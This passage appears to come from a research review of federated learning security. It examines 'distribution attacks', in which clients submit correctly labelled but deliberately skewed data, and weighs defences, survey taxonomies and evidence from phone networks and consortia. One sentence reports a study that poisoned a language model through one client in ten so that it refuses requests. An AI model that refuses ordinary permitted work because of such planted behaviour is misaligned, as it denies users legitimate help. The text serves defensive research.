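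Sun and colleagues tested seven attacks that used crafted updates, but no distribution attacks. Correctly labelled data with skewed class proportions produce the kind of combination that FUSE accepts. An attack designed to stay within the accepted combinations cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. In FUSE's simplified model, correctly labelled data with some class mix could produce updates in the same directions as this attack, so the result gives an idea of the risk from distribution attacks.

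FairFed and FairTrade, which address gaps between groups of people, both depend on honest clients. A malicious client can misreport the local fairness that FairFed uses to set that client's weight, or skip the fairness training that FairTrade requires. The experiments in the previous section tested both methods against an altered training objective. They also tested FairFed against EAB-FL, which combines selected genuine examples with changes to training. No one seems to have tested FairTrade against a distribution attack.

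| Defence | What a client could falsify | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Krum and trimmed mean, equal weights | Only the update itself | BadSampler; amplified one-sided data; many others |
| Rejecting updates that reduce fairness (Rance and Svoboda) | Only the update itself | Amplified one-sided data |
| BoBa | Only the update itself | Backdoors |
| AntiFLipper | Class counts and correct predictions | Label flipping |
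| FUSE | The loss by which it multiplies its update | Crafted updates |
| FairFed | Its local fairness | EAB-FL; altered objective |
| FairTrade | Whether it trains for fairness | Altered objective |

Krum, BoBa, FUSE and AntiFLipper's second check all require access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents. Rahman and colleagues suggest that secure aggregation could at least hide the class counts, since the server needs only their totals, but they have not built this version. Each client would calculate its own $r_j$ and report that single number, which a malicious client could also falsify. A server with suitable test data can still check the finished global model by class and group, because this requires no information about individual clients.

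## Surveys and evidence from deployed systems

### How surveys classify distribution attacks

Recent surveys of federated learning cover both poisoning and skewed data, but they mostly treat skew as a defect that no attacker caused. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists two main data poisoning techniques, label flipping and backdoors. It discusses skew separately, in a part on how researchers split datasets among honest clients.

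Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, also describe skew as a problem that arises without malice, for example when hospitals treat different kinds of patients. They present FedProx as one remedy. It adds a term to each client's training objective to keep its model close to the global one, but a malicious client can leave the term out.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* lists data skew under "other risk factors", separately from poisoning. In its example, poor people avoid hospitals because of the cost, so a model learns that they do not get certain diseases. A hospital that deliberately withheld poor patients' records would create the same gap in the data. A distribution attack could fit under the paper's short passage on misinformation, which mentions clients that contribute deliberately misleading data and counts biased results as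 misinformation.

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies poisoning in more detail, distinguishing attacks on labels, artificially generated samples, data from outside the original distribution, and collusion between participants. An attack in which a client keeps only its photos of cats fits none of these categories, because the photos are real and correctly labelled and the client can act alone. Raj P V and colleagues place clean-label poisoning under attacks on labels, describe it as modifying inputs, and consider it unfeasible with non-IID data. That judgement does not apply to distribution attacks, which are harder to notice when honest clients' data differ.

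In *FedThief*, Zhang and Ye (2025) classify BadSampler as a clean-label attack, alongside two kinds of label flipping. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that attackers can exploit skewed local updates to manipulate the global model, which is close to describing a distribution attack.

The US standards institute NIST lists federated learning among the methods covered by its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. By these criteria, a distribution attack is a poisoning attack during training. It violates the system's availability if it makes the model worse for everyone, and its integrity if it causes specific errors. Label flipping fits the same description, and only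 the attacker's capabilities could distinguish the two, since a distribution attacker must be able to choose examples but doesn't need to be able to change their labels.

### Effects on what researchers test

These categories influence which experiments researchers run. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) compared model poisoning with data poisoning but left out clean-label attacks. They define these attacks as imperceptible changes to data whose labels someone certifies, and nobody inspects a client's data. They also write that the attacks require access to the global model during training, and that federated learning doesn't provide it. But the server sends that model to every client it selects, and their own attack starts from it. In any case, a client can drop a class from its data without making imperceptible changes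 or having access to the model.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, likewise call clean-label poisoning irrelevant for phones, and their data poisoning experiments all use false labels. Using false labels makes sense for an attacker who only wants to reduce accuracy, because nothing forces that attacker to keep the labels true. But some attackers have reasons to keep them true, such as avoiding defences that detect false labels or having an innocent explanation if someone looks at the data.

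The poisoning tests in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* measure how much worse a model gets at recognising one chosen class. When 10% of clients were malicious, the model's score for ankle boots fell from 97.0% to 44.9%, while its score for the other classes stayed at about 88%. The passage on skew reports no experiment, and the remedies it suggests, such as balanced sampling, are meant for honest data.

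### Phone networks

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most attack experiments assume far too many malicious clients. Earlier work on attacks that reduce overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million malicious phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider up to 0.1% of clients plausible for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone's software.

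The paper bases these limits on surveys of real systems, discussions among experts and the cost of an attack. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, so enough phones to make up 0.01% of a billion users would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app and avoid detection. A team with these skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, so they know such systems well but also have an interest in the conclusion.

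The experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated phones, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them per round. The table shows accuracy with plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

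The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because they come from the paper's introduction and differ from those in its results section, which gives a loss of about 5 points for label flipping and 2 for model poisoning.

The losses are small mainly because most rounds include no attacker. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about one round in twenty includes any. The label flippers did this much damage only because each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 relabelled examples, about a thousand times as many as an average honest client had on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The extra data made their updates larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each client may use. Such a limit would also restrict a distribution attacker's influence, but not its choice of examples.

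Simple defences worked well. Norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a maximum size, kept accuracy losses below 1 point for most attacks, even with 1% malicious clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the strongest model poisoning attack reduced accuracy by less than 5 points under norm-bounding and not at all under the trimmed mean.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust in practice, but their evidence supports this better for systems with a defence than for plain averaging. A loss of 9 or 10 points when one client in 10,000 is malicious is not small. They also call losses of 2 and 5 points "very low", although they argue earlier that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service. Like Liu and colleagues, they measure accuracy by the model's best round, which can hide later damage.

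They did not measure bias. In the two-class calculation, an attacker with 0.1% of the weight widens the gap between classes by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the attacker can have much more influence over a small group. Suppose a million of a billion users write in a certain dialect, and an attacker trains 100,000 phones on one-sided text in that dialect. The attacker controls only 0.01% of all phones but 9% of those with text in the dialect.

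Researchers have not generally adopted the lower percentages. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones. Fake clients may be cheaper than hacked phones, since one computer might imitate many devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients because they assume that real systems can already keep them out. They argue that a company that can't do this should fix the problem before using federated learning.

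### Dilution by averaging

Nguyen and colleagues also report that averaging can dilute mislabelled data so much that they have little effect. They discuss this under backdoors, but the test they cite, by Bhagoji and colleagues, did not use a trigger. In that test, one of ten clients tried to make the global model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The client added 1,000 copies of the picture with the false label to its training data, and in one version it also added a little random noise to each copy. The attack failed completely, although about 50 poisoned examples had been enough in earlier work on centralised training.

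The test used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, so each of the ten clients held about 6,000. The copies made up about a seventh of the malicious client's data but less than 2% of all the data. The nine honest clients together held about 5,400 correctly labeled sandal images, which trained the model toward the correct label. When the attacker instead trained directly on the false label and multiplied its update by ten, the model made the intended mistake with almost complete confidence.

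The result is therefore strong evidence that one client in ten cannot easily plant a single error that thousands of honest examples contradict, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of altered data. Al Mamun and colleagues used one client in ten to teach a language model to refuse requests, and the refusals survived averaging, probably because few honest examples contradicted them. Dilution also offers little protection against a hospital that withholds the only records of a rare disease.

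### What the attacker needs to know

Many experiments also assume that the attacker knows more than a real one would. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 28 studies of attacks on machine learning in factories, power grids and other industrial systems. Half of the studies assumed only attackers with full knowledge of the model, and 21% assumed only attackers with no inside knowledge. The reviewers treat results from full-knowledge attacks as an upper limit on the damage. They consider poisoning credible in federated learning because participants can influence the training, but say it needs more justification when one organisation trains a model on its own stored data.

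This criticism applies to distribution attackers who pick the most harmful examples, but not to those who simply drop a class or group.

Alsaidlani and colleagues also argue that realistic attacks on industrial systems must stay within physical limits. A fake vibration reading, for example, should be one that the machine could produce. An attacker who only selects genuine readings meets this condition, but may have to keep or drop whole stretches of consecutive readings, because gaps could break the sequence that a monitoring system relies on.

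### Small consortia

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning is "completely ineffective" in consortia, even with plain averaging. The attackers in their experiment are individual customers or patients who give false data to the organisations. The experiment does not cover an organisation that manipulates its own training data, even though one member of a ten-hospital consortium has far more influence than a botnet of phones.

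Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by a member unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In their view, an attack would require several members to collude or one to hack the system, at the risk of prosecution. A distribution attack requires neither, because a hospital, for example, already decides which records to use. It can also have legitimate reasons to exclude some, such as missing consent or poor data quality.

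Members may also have a motive to attack. Zhang and Ye point out that companies in a consortium can be competitors as well as partners, and that an attacker who damages the shared model usually damages its own model too. In their FedThief attack, the malicious client sends harmful updates but keeps a better private model, which combines its own training with what it learns from the global model. FedThief is model poisoning, but an attacker who alters only its data distribution could gain a similar advantage more simply, by withholding its most valuable records from the shared training and later using them to improve its own copy of the global model.

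The table compares an attacker who controls 0.1% of the phones in a large network with one member of a consortium of ten equal-sized organisations. It assumes plain averaging and 50 phones per round.

| | Phone network | Consortium of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.1% | 10% |
| Rounds that include the attacker | About 5% | All |
| Gap added in the two-class calculation | About 0.05 points | About 5 points |
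| Access to the model during training | Only by breaking into phones | Normal, since members run the training themselves |
| Likely motive | Damaging a competitor's service | Gaining an advantage over other members |
| Identity of the attacker | Probably unknown | One of ten known organisations |

Being identifiable should deter some attackers. The consortium could also retrain the model, leaving out one member at a time, to see whose data cause a gap. But this would not show whether the member had chosen its data to cause harm. An auditor would have to compare the training data with the hospital's full records to establish that.

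### Attacks on real systems

All the attacks described so far took place in experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate what an attacker could plausibly do rather than counting recorded attacks. It is unknown whether anyone has carried out a distribution attack on a deployed system.

A lack of reported data poisoning in deployed federated systems would be weak evidence that it has not happened. The operator cannot inspect clients' data, and secure aggregation may also hide their individual updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because it has nothing to compare the model with. Even if the company measures a bias, honest clients may have caused it. A consortium that discovered an attack might prefer to settle the matter privately.

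Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has attacked a particular system, and that the operator would notice and report only 5% of attacks. Hearing of no attack then lowers the probability only to 9.5%. If the operator would report 90% of attacks, hearing of none would lower it to about 1%. A lack of reports would therefore be more reassuring if it came from consortia that regularly audit how their members select data.
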